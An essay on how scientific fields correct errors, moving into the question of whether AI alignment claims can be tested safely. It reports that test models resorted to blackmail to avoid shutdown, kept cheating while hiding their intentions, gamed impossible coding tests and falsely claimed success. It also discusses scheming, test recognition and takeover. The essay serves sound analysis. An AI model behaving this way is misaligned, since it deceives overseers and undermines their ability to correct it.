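Retirement does not appear in the formula because both camps lose members at the same rate. Growth in σ is slow near zero, because few people are training students in the better view, and near 100%, because few people are left to replace. As long as the discriminating power is above zero, the better view eventually wins.

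How long the better view takes to spread depends on the discriminating power. If each established scientist trains one student every five years (λ = 0.2), the better view needs about 59 years to grow from 5% of the field to 95% when the discriminating power is 0.5, and about 294 years when it is 0.1. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experiments slows the removal of bad theories in the social sciences but does not prevent it, and this is correct in a field of unbiased scientists.

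Akerlof and Michaillat then add a bias, ε, towards one's own side, equal in both camps. The chance that a candidate with the better view is rejected falls by the fraction ε when the evaluator shares that view and rises by the same fraction when the evaluator does not. The chance that a candidate with the worse view is accepted rises by the same fraction when the evaluator shares that view and falls by it otherwise. With α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, a candidate with the better view has a 40% chance of rejection by an evaluator from the same camp and 60% by one from the other camp. A candidate with the worse view has a 48% chance of acceptance by an evaluator from the same camp and 32% by one from the other.

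A candidate's overall chances now depend on which camp is larger, since the larger camp supplies more of the evaluators:

| Share of the field holding the better view | Success rate, better view | Success rate, worse view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| 22% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 58.0% | 33.6% |

In a field where only 10% hold the better view, its candidates do worse than their rivals despite their better research. Its share shrinks, the next generation of evaluators is even more hostile, and the better view dies out. At 22% the candidates are level, and above that the better view gains. The general formula for this threshold share is

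½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ ((α + β) × ε)]

With the numbers above, (1 − α − β) ÷ (α + β) is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.556, and half of 1 − 0.556 is 0.222.

Suppose a better experiment cuts β, the chance that the field accepts a holder of the worse view, from 0.4 to 0.3. The formula then gives a negative number, which means there is no threshold. Even when almost nobody holds the better view, candidates who hold it succeed 40% of the time and their rivals 36%, so it grows from any starting share. The threshold disappears once the discriminating power reaches ε ÷ (1 + ε), which is 0.167 here, and the better experiment raises that power from 0.1 to 0.2.

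Even a small bias can have this effect if the tests are poor. With a discriminating power of 0.01 and a bias of 5%, a new view needs initial support from about 40% of the field. As the discriminating power approaches zero, this threshold approaches 50%, however small the bias is.

The better view can also recover after its share has sunk to 5%. With the same α and ε as before, it starts to do so once β falls below about 0.35. The cost of tests therefore matters here in a different way than in the rule for when a test is worth running, because a cheap, clear experiment can reverse a field's direction as well as speed up its progress.

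The idea came from experiments in which entomologists put two species of beetle in jars of flour. To their surprise, the species better suited to flour sometimes died out. Beetles eat eggs, and prefer those of the other species, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the model, also applies it to promotions in large organizations, where people with mistaken beliefs can end up controlling the top ranks.

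Akerlof and Michaillat's historical cases include Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy can have more productive capacity than people are willing and able to pay to use. A Harvard professor replied that merely stating the case showed its absurdity. In an 1895 book on the idea, Crocker complained that no professional economist had ever publicly recognized his arguments. Economists stopped dismissing the idea only after the Great Depression and John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Crocker's case fits the model well, but they chose their four cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot also confirm it.

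They also found that the better view can still lose even if committees decide who gets a post, its supporters are more biased than their opponents, or they train more students. The weakest part of the model is the assumption, kept throughout, that established scientists never change their minds. Even with perfect tests, so that every holder of the worse view fails and every holder of the better view succeeds, the better view would take 29 years to grow from 5% to 95% at one student every five years. But geologists accepted moving continents about four years after the decisive test, and ulcer specialists accepted the bacterial cause in about one. Hull and his colleagues also found many conversions among Darwin's contemporaries.

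The model therefore describes a field much better before a decisive test than after one. Akerlof and Michaillat allow for a few conversions when a new view first appears, since somebody has to hold it to begin with, but they take the number of early converts as given. In their model, a strong result that converted a quarter of a field at once would carry the field past a threshold of 22%.

### Stopping the tests too early

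In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model in which a community of unbiased scientists who change their minds can still settle on the wrong answer. He adapted a framework from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal that treats research as a choice between slot machines.

Suppose doctors have a familiar treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 55% of the time, though they do not know this. Each doctor starts with some opinion about the treatments. In each round, doctors give patients whichever treatment seems better to them, see their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to, and revise their opinions by the rules of probability.

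If the new treatment does poorly in a few early trials by bad luck, the doctors who hear about them switch to the familiar one. Once everyone has switched, nobody produces more results on the new treatment, so nothing can correct the false impression. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because doctors who wrongly favour a treatment keep using it and see it fail.

In a densely connected community, every doctor hears the same misleading results, so all of them may abandon the better treatment at once. In a sparse one, such as a ring where each doctor hears from only two others, some doctors have not heard those results and keep testing. Zollman found that sparse communities were slower to agree but more often right. Strong initial opinions can also help, because doctors who are slow to give up a treatment generate more data on it. Combining strong opinions with sparse communication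 worked badly, because the doctors took far too long to agree.

Palmer's ulcer study, Zollman's own example, went wrong because of a poor stain, which is a different problem from bad luck.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of numbers in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that the benefit of sparse communication appears mainly when the problem is hard, which is to say when the treatments are nearly equal, each scientist runs few trials, or the community is small. The reason is easy to see from the chance that a single scientist's results are misleading, with the better treatment succeeding less than half the time:

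| True success rate of the better treatment | Trials | Chance that fewer than half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 26% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% |
| 55% | 1,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 10 | 5% |

Scientists who run 1,000 trials each are almost never misled, so they can share all their results with everyone at little risk. With ten trials each, one scientist in four gets a misleading result when the difference is small. An expensive test limits how many trials each scientist can afford, which pushes a field towards the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears.

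Even then, the damage may be modest. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor ran a version of the model with ten scientists, each doing five trials per round. The difference between the options was again 55% against 50%, which makes the problem fairly hard. On average across many networks, the community settled on the better option in 96% of runs.

A competing model does not support the idea that communication does harm. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) represents a theory as a branching set of hypotheses, each taking about thirty days of research to explore. As scientists explore, they discover objections from rival theories and look for replies. They periodically count how many of each theory's hypotheses can be defended, and switch to a rival if their own theory falls too far behind. Reading other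 people's work takes a day away from their research.

Borg and colleagues simulated communities of 10 to 100 scientists and varied how often research groups shared their findings. Groups that never shared did worst. Constant sharing succeeded about as often as occasional sharing and was often faster. When scientists kept quiet about objections to their own theory, communities whose groups each worked on a single theory were less successful.

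The disagreement with Zollman comes partly from how the models treat evidence. In Zollman's model, a result can point the wrong way by chance. In the model by Borg and colleagues, scientists may have an incomplete picture, but any objection they find is real, so spreading it is much less likely to mislead anyone. Borg and colleagues also set an easier standard for success. They require only that no theory end up with more scientists than the best one, whereas Zollman looked for agreement on the best one. Laboratory sciences with small, noisy experiments seem closer to Zollman's case. Borg and colleagues describe their own model as still too simple to tell us much about real research.

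### When scientists know better and go along

Weatherall and O'Connor mainly studied what happens when scientists also like to do what their colleagues do. They give the example of Charles Maitland, the physician who supervised the inoculation of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son against smallpox in Turkey in the early 1700s. Maitland knew the practice worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians.

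In their model, a scientist gives each option a score, which is its expected success rate plus a bonus for conformity:

k × (a − b) + expected success rate

Here a is the number of the scientist's contacts who chose that option in the last round, b is the number who chose the other, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. Each scientist picks the option with the higher score and shares the results with their contacts.

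Suppose a scientist correctly believes that the options succeed 50% and 55% of the time, and has five contacts, all using the worse one. With k at 0.1, the worse option scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the better one scores −0.5 + 0.55 = 0.05, so the scientist chooses the worse option, as the contacts do. With k at 0.0005, the scores are 0.5025 and 0.5475, so the scientist chooses the better option.

In simulations, raising k from near zero to 0.1 cut the share of communities that settled on the better option from 96% to 55%, little better than chance. Most communities still appeared to agree. With k at 1, all the scientists in a community acted alike in 99% of runs, but they all believed their choice was the better one in only about 16%. In the rest, some scientists privately thought the other option was better but never tried it, so their colleagues never saw the evidence that might have changed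 their minds.

Conformity did much more harm when there were more options. With k at 0.5, a community choosing among five options, one of them better than the rest, found the best one 19% of the time, about the same as picking at random. Without conformity, it did so more than 88% of the time.

The pattern of contacts also mattered. With k at 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring settled on the better option in 87% of runs. Adding one person in the centre, connected to everybody, cut this to 57%. The central person has the most influence but also feels the most pressure to conform. Not every central figure feels this pressure. Weatherall and O'Connor note that Princess Caroline, who had her daughters inoculated in 1722 and made the practice fashionable, had great influence without much need to fit in.

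Conformity did less harm when the better option was much better, since a large advantage can outweigh the bonus for conforming. It also did less harm if scientists sometimes acted on their own beliefs regardless of their colleagues. Even a few such experiments produced results that others could learn from, though low rates of experimenting changed little.

Weatherall and O'Connor do not claim that conformity explains any particular historical case. After Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that handwashing prevented deaths from childbed fever, obstetricians in Vienna refused to wash their hands. They may have wanted to fit in, thought his theory too unlikely for his figures to persuade them, or distrusted any evidence from him. These explanations call for very different remedies, and it is hard to tell from the record of what people did which one applies.

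### Hearing which theory others favour

In most of these models, scientists compare options whose success they can count. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, instead study a choice between explanations, using combustion as their example. In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burnt solid should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, the solid takes up oxygen and should gain mass.

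Each simulated chemist has a set of predictions and a running total of support for each of the two theories. In every round, each total changes according to how well its theory predicted the new observation. The chemists see burnt solids lose mass for the first 80 rounds and gain mass after that.

The simulated community first favours phlogiston. After the evidence changes, the chemists are slow to switch and go through a period of uncertainty. The delay comes from the support that phlogiston has already built up. In a simplified case where each early observation doubled the odds in favour of phlogiston and each later one halved them, the chemists would need 80 later observations to return to even odds after 80 early ones. The delay in the simulation does not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the theories' predictions also change along the way.

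Hallgren and colleagues then gave most of the chemists poor evidence. Four of the 24 chemists still saw everything clearly after the change, while the other 20 gave the crucial measurements only 1% of their normal weight. The 20 switched to oxygen when the chemists told one another which theory they favoured and how strongly. Without these exchanges, the 20 had still not fully switched after 520 rounds.

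The switch was slower when chemists shared only their predictions than when they shared nothing. This was probably because chemists who heard better estimates from their neighbours corrected the predictions of their phlogiston theory, so it fitted the new observations better and lost support more slowly. Real scientists sometimes do this too, as astronomers did when they kept adding circles to the Earth-centred system to make it fit.

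Hallgren and colleagues list several limits of their simulation. They supplied both theories from the start, so nobody had to invent the oxygen theory, and the simulated chemists could not choose their experiments. The change in the evidence is also artificial, because burning metals had always gained mass. Historically, chemists changed what they measured and how much weight they gave it. The simulation shows that such a delay can happen among people who reason sensibly, but it gives no estimate of how long the delay should last.

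### Where the models disagree, and what the measurements support

The models differ most in whether established scientists can change their minds and in what they blame for a lasting error:

| Model | Can established scientists change their minds? | What keeps an error going | Main delay affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Michaillat | No | Bias in appointments, with weak tests | Before agreement |
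| Zollman | Yes | Everyone stops testing the better option | Before the test |
| Borg and colleagues | Yes | Too little sharing of objections | Before agreement |
| Weatherall and O'Connor | Yes, but they may not act on it | The wish to match colleagues | Before the test and before practice changes |
| Hallgren and colleagues | Yes | Support built up under earlier evidence | Before agreement |

Weatherall and O'Connor find that following others does harm, while Hallgren and colleagues find that hearing others' verdicts helps. These results are compatible because a verdict in the combustion model reflects how much evidence its holder has seen, whereas pressure to conform is unrelated to evidence. Zollman argued in a separate 2010 paper that copying the majority can improve a group's judgement if each member starts with independent information that is better than a guess. The value of a consensus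 to an outsider therefore depends on whether its members made up their minds separately. The figures from Danchev and colleagues suggest that many in drug research did not, since papers with an author in common almost never disagreed.

Those figures also give some support for sparse communities, but Zollman worried about scientists hearing each other's results too quickly, whereas Danchev and colleagues measured how much authorship overlapped between papers. A field could publish every result immediately and still have independent teams, and nothing in the measurements suggests that this would be harmful. Since Zollman's effect also fades when experiments are large, the case for restricting communication is weak, and much weaker than the case for funding independent teams that use different methods.

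The evidence on Akerlof and Michaillat's model is mixed. The studies of Darwin's contemporaries and of geologists contradict its assumption that established scientists never convert, so its timings are unreliable. The rise in outsiders' papers after a leader's death fits the idea that the dominant camp influences who enters a field. It fits the conformity model about as well, because outsiders who avoid a living leader's subject are also not acting on what they think. Nobody has measured ε or k in a real scientific field, so we cannot tell how much each mechanism contributes.

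No study has tested the threshold itself. Researchers would need to follow many pairs of rival views from the start, knowing which was better, and see whether views with little early support died out more often than their merits would predict. The historical record is a biased sample, because we usually learn that a rejected view was better only if someone revives it, and otherwise its field still counts it as an error it corrected. Crocker is known as a neglected economist because Keynes and the Great Depression made his idea respectable forty years later.

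## Alignment claims whose decisive test is unsafe or unaffordable

Geologists were wrong about the continents for half a century without hurting anybody, whereas harmful heart drugs very probably killed a great many patients. In both fields, people were still able to correct the error when the evidence arrived. Some plans for aligning AI systems assume that people will again be able to do so.

### How a roughly right system could be enough

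In Christiano's broad sense, a corrigible system also keeps people informed about what it does and in control of it. Developers might get all this from a system that acts on its overseer's short-term wishes. Such a system would stop when its overseer pressed the off button, because the overseer wants it to stop. It would need only a rough model of human wishes to predict that people do not want it to lie to them.

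Christiano argues that an agent with goals of its own will usually prefer to build other agents with the same goals. If it has picked up a slightly distorted version of what people want, it passes the distortion on, and the next system may add another. A corrigible system tries to build a successor that shares its overseer's preferences, even while it is still partly mistaken about them, because it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam, since small errors tend to be corrected.

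To illustrate what this requires with made-up numbers, suppose each generation of systems adds one unit of new error. If every system copies its own preferences faithfully, the error after 20 generations is 20 units. If every system also repairs half of the error it inherits, the total never rises above two. But a large enough error would damage corrigibility, and then the repairs would stop. If that happens at five units and each system repairs only a tenth of what it inherits, the total passes five in the seventh generation. The repairs therefore have to keep up with new errors while the total is still small.

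Christiano lists several limits of corrigibility. Some small changes to a corrigible system would still make it lose that property, so developers have to find designs whose likely successors stay corrigible. A system that learns corrigibility from examples may fail in situations unlike its training, and corrigibility doesn't protect against such failures. He also distinguishes the system he wants from one that cooperates only because it shares people's long-term goals, which would become their adversary if its goals differed even slightly from theirs.

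The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. In 2017 he thought programmers could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably". That qualification matters because developers need some way to tell whether they have succeeded.

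For research, the hope is to build a correctable AI system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike considers this a much easier goal than aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Carlsmith argues that building such a research system is no harder than safely building a superintelligence, and very likely easier, because a safe superintelligence could do this research and a weaker system probably could too.

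Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also suggests a remedy for models that judge poorly which research is worth doing. Researchers could let the models try many things, filter the findings, and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication removes errors due to chance, but not a fault that every repetition shares, such as Palmer's stain.

### Four claims, ranked by the cost of testing them

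Claims about alignment differ enormously in how hard they are to check:

| Claim | Decisive test | Main cost | What happens in the test if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system refuses a known kind of request | Send it thousands of such requests | A little computing time | A tester receives some harmful text |
| A training fix removes a known fault | Compare systems trained with and without the fix on fresh cases | Training runs, and cases the system does not recognize as tests | The fault returns and developers try another fix |
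| A system has no hidden objective | Read its objectives directly | A missing instrument | The instrument shows the objective |
| A system will stay safe when more capable than any yet tested | Build the more capable system and give it a real chance to do serious harm | Danger | The harm happens |

Testing refusals is close to ordinary quality control. If a system correctly refuses all 3,000 requests in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand requests of that kind. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a capable system has practically unlimited possible inputs, so no finite set of tests can establish its safety in general. But when someone finds a new wording that gets through, developers can add it to their list of requests to refuse and retrain the system.

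A training fix is harder to test, because training can hide a fault instead of removing it. Leike describes a successful fix for several early 2025 models that would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote new training data against this kind of harmful behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards its rate in tests was essentially zero. But the models might merely have learned to recognize the tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more likely to notice that it was in a test. The model then noticed tests less often and also behaved better, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. In a 2025 experiment that Carlsmith cites, however, training did hide the fault. Researchers trained a model not to state bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it kept cheating without stating them.

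No test can yet show decisively whether an AI system has a hidden objective. Researchers might catch a system pursuing one, but a system that behaves well in every test may still have one and have nothing to gain from misbehaving there. Good behaviour therefore fits both possibilities, just as healing with acid-blocking drugs fit both theories of what causes ulcers. Researchers have begun to use substitute tests, such as planting an objective in a model and seeing whether others can find it.

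On the last claim, Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely run the test people care about most, which is whether a superintelligence would refrain from taking over when it really could. A test is worth running when p × q × L > C, where L is the loss that correction would avoid. If the test exposes the error only by letting a harm H happen, the expected cost C is at least p × q × H. The test is then worth running only if L is larger than H, even if it has no other costs.

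Medical trials usually do far less harm than the errors they could correct. In CAST, 37 more patients died on the two heart drugs than on placebo, perhaps a 250th of the number the drugs killed outside the trial in the same ten months. If a test of an alignment claim ends with people permanently losing control of an AI system, there is no larger loss for a correction to prevent, and perhaps nobody able to make it.

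Most failures of a more capable system would probably be much smaller than that. A system might wreck a company's records or break into a competitor's computers, and developers would learn from the failure while society could recover from the damage. The argument therefore applies fully only to systems with a real chance of doing irreversible harm, and nobody knows when such systems will arrive or how clearly developers will recognize them.

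Carlsmith also argues that untested situations can be predictable. Before handing Bob a butcher knife, he can be quite confident that Bob won't stab him with it. He has a point, since scientists often predict things they have never observed. But our confidence in Bob also rests on the countless other people who have held knives, nearly all of them harmlessly, and no such record exists for AI systems that could overpower everyone. Vine and Matthews predicted magnetic stripes that nobody had yet measured, but most geologists accepted the prediction only after ship measurements confirmed it.

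### How a confident assessment can be wrong

Developers have to decide whether to release the next system even if nobody runs the dangerous test. Bowkis and three co-authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to align the next. People and many copies of the current system do the research and combine it into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy that system, which then helps to align its successor.

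Safe, in this plan, mainly means not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first system in the chain is not scheming, so that nobody is sabotaging the research. They also leave aside the case in which researchers fail to align the next system and know it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers cannot directly measure whether an advanced system is aligned, so they measure proxies and judge what the results imply.
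2. People make systematic mistakes in these judgements, and AI systems that learn from people's approval will make mistakes that people miss.
3. Researchers cannot rely on trial and error to expose the mistakes, because the feedback that would expose them is a misaligned system doing harm.
4. An overall safety assessment can therefore look compelling and be badly wrong, although no AI system doing the research is scheming.

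It is hard to dispute that alignment claims rest on proxies. Researchers can measure how honestly a model answers test questions, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, or try a technique on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about a different, more capable system in real use. The cardiologists who trusted extra heartbeats as a guide to sudden death made the same kind of judgement, with far more experience of patients than anyone has of advanced AI.

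It is harder to show that these judgements are systematically flawed than that they are fallible. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. For others, they argue that expert judgement is systematically flawed, citing cases from the history of science in which whole fields rejected well-supported ideas. Their main example is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel through. It shows that experts can agree on something false for a long time, but physicists gave it up after a safe experiment and a better theory, so it is also an example of trial and error working.

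Alignment research provides better evidence. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano and still could not work out who was right. If reviewers cannot settle a dispute between two honest humans, there is little reason to think they could reliably judge subtle arguments from a machine.

Training on approval makes matters worse by leaving only the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI system's research contains 100 errors and reviewers notice 80. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so those 80 kinds of error gradually disappear. The research is much better, but reviewers notice none of the 20 remaining errors, so a developer who judged quality by how many errors reviewers found would conclude that the research had become flawless.

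AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. Current models make many cruder errors. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on such tasks. People caught these errors, so they show that the systems are unreliable but not that their errors would go unnoticed. Researchers can count unnoticed errors only in experiments where the errors were planted.

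Researchers can reach the wrong conclusion even when every individual study is sound, if the studies share a false assumption. Suppose they initially think the next system is equally likely to be scheming or honest, and it then passes ten studies. An honest system would pass every study, while a scheming one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming system would pass every study if it is false. The same results then leave about a 9% chance of scheming, roughly ninety times higher. AI researchers built from the same model are likely to add more shared errors, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

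The argument depends mostly on the step about trial and error, because the history of science offers an answer to the other steps. People misjudge, their colleagues test the result, and they find the error. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes some alignment tasks as "unsafe to verify", meaning that nobody can safely get feedback from their outcomes. Developers trying to make a system more capable can train it, measure it against a benchmark and try again, but an alignment researcher who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may discover the mistake only after developers have deployed it.

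Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that this could happen, but they don't estimate how often it would. An over-confident assessment does serious harm only if the system is misaligned and capable enough to cause it. Two research groups could agree with every step of the argument and still differ greatly over the risk, depending on how likely they think misalignment is. Hubinger (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned, but still titled the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

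### If each system is only slightly stronger than the last

Leike expects the automated researcher to arrive through many incremental improvements, so that developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. Early in 2025 the models' behaviour worried him so much that he wrote a memo about it to his colleagues at Anthropic. Between May and November, Anthropic's models improved markedly on its main measure, automated auditing, in which one model tries to lead another into misbehaving, for example as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and a third judges the result. The improvement encouraged him, and he concluded that fairly simple changes to training were very effective.

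People easily survived these errors while correcting them. To keep doing so, they need more time between the first visible sign of a fault and serious harm than it takes to find and fix the fault. Suppose a fix takes six months and the signs appear two generations before the harm. If developers release a new generation every four months, they have eight months, which is enough. If AI systems shorten that interval to two months, developers have only four months, which is too little. *Alignment is not solved* acknowledges that automated research may speed up progress and leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

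Small steps also help only with faults that grow gradually. A system that behaves well because it has no chance of getting what it wants will keep behaving well through small improvements in its ability, then change suddenly when it gets a chance. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first models able to automate alignment research might not be scheming either if they arrived soon and resembled current ones. If he is right, this problem comes up later, when those models have to judge their more capable successors.

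Smaller steps between generations also mean more handovers. If each handover has a 2% chance of an undetected serious error, the chance of at least one in 20 handovers is 33%. Halving both the size of each step and its risk gives 40 handovers at 1%, and the total is still 33%. Halving the step size therefore reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk of each handover by more than half, or if later systems repair earlier errors. Christiano hopes for such repairs, so small steps depend on the basin of corrigibility and do not replace it.

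Leike's stronger argument is that developers only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read and understand. If that system turned out to be flawed, people would very probably survive the discovery. But he also describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still follow what models do. For systems beyond that level, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. The human-level researchers would have to solve that problem, and the decisive test of their solution would still be dangerous.

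### How much of the work is ordinary engineering

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Normal science, like physics or biology, has no single score, but people can check its ideas with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, with advantages over biology because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model, repeat an experiment as often as they like, and get results at computer speed.

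Leike lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable, including weak-to-strong generalization, which tests whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. Almost every error in such work is survivable, because a failed experiment on a weak model wastes only some computing time. This is a good reply to the view that alignment research cannot correct itself at all, and it applies well to the claims in the top half of the table.

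The standard measure of weak-to-strong generalization is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and a strong model trained on the supervisor's answers scores 75%, the last model has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate this, so they can use the measure only on questions that somebody can already answer. They have to judge for themselves whether the result carries over to questions that nobody can answer.

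Carlsmith largely accepts this. He thinks that even the case for trusting a human-level AI researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He proposes automating the measurable research first and using it to find out which methods of checking the rest can be trusted. He also recognizes that an error in the final assessment is worse than an error in ordinary engineering. Engineers can start another training run if a flaw spoils the first, but after a flaw in a safety assessment "you might not get to 'try again'".

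Leike reports less success on hard fuzzy tasks, where judgement matters most. His team spent a good part of 2025 on them and made little progress, for reasons it did not really understand. He thinks automated research may not depend on solving them, partly because decisions that call for research taste take up only a small fraction of his colleagues' time. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. Palmer's choice of stain, for example, was important but can't have taken long.

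Errors in measurable work also get corrected only if somebody checks for them. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and one person did the coding. A new paper also usually can't cite a replication of the result it announces, though it could cite an outside audit done before publication. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the field lacks independent checks. The finding is still plausible for a young field, since even psychologists, with a century of practice, rarely repeated one another's experiments.

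### What cheap AI labour can buy

AI systems already reduce the human labor that alignment research requires. *Alignment is not solved* reports that by the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Carlsmith imagines automated researchers running enormous sets of behavioural tests and looking for patterns that predict how models will act in new situations.

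Cheaper labour could make it worth testing alignment claims that nobody would otherwise have bothered to test, as the Swedish heart registry did in cardiology. It reduces the money and researchers' time that tests require, and it may help to build missing instruments, such as a reliable way to read a model's objectives. With that instrument, the third claim in the table would be in nearly the same position as the second. Such an instrument seems to me the most valuable thing that automated researchers could produce, because it could expose a dangerous system before the system did anything.

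For the fourth claim, however, labour was never the main obstacle, because the decisive test would mean letting a catastrophe happen even if the labour were free. Repeating a weak test does not help much either. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a field escapes the threshold that holds back a better view when its tests become clearer, and running unclear tests more often does not make them clearer. Cheap research may even make checking harder, since Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to hurry when they have far more to read.

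The same labour also makes more capable systems easier to build. Survival therefore depends on whether alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research, which is the comparison Griffin thinks people should make. If both become ten times faster, the warning time for a fault could fall from two years to about ten weeks. Researchers could then run ten times as many experiments in a week, but a government or a company board would not decide ten times as fast.

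Researchers can make part of the fourth claim's test safer by limiting what the new system can do. Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to be easier to confine if people do nothing with it except examine its internal workings. People could survive a mistake at that stage if the confinement held, but the system might be able to disguise what the examiners see. Carlsmith considers such deception a crucial problem for all experiments on advanced AI and thinks research on weaker systems can help with it.

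People can also gain time by slowing down. Carlsmith wants this restraint even if automated alignment research succeeds, because rushing that research while capabilities explode would be extremely dangerous. Automated researchers could encourage restraint by producing persuasive evidence of danger. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that international coordination and heavy spending on safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. This is one person's judgement, and no calculation could make it much firmer. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, which would mean that their effort partly determines whether an error is survivable.

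## Substitutes for the decisive test in alignment research, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can safely test a very capable AI system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so alignment researchers run safer tests and judge how much the results reveal. The usefulness of those results depends on how closely the test is tied to the real question. Cardiologists went wrong on this point when they used extra heartbeats as a guide to sudden death.

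### Repairing faults that benchmarks measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten well-known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and reward hacking (satisfying the measure of a goal instead of the goal). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small open model. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

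Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any one of them unimproved. They rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one more benchmark for each fault from the agents.

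The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, Anthropic's open-source automated auditing tool. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over, so using several different proxies at once accounted for much of the value.

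Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the ten faults. The ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the graphics processors. The researchers were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours, so one human idea could cost up to $1,200.

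The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted one idea without seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by about three points through luck, the best would look about eight points better than it was. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference when 30 runs with one were compared with 30 without. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks, and a mistake at that stage would not have shown up in any score.

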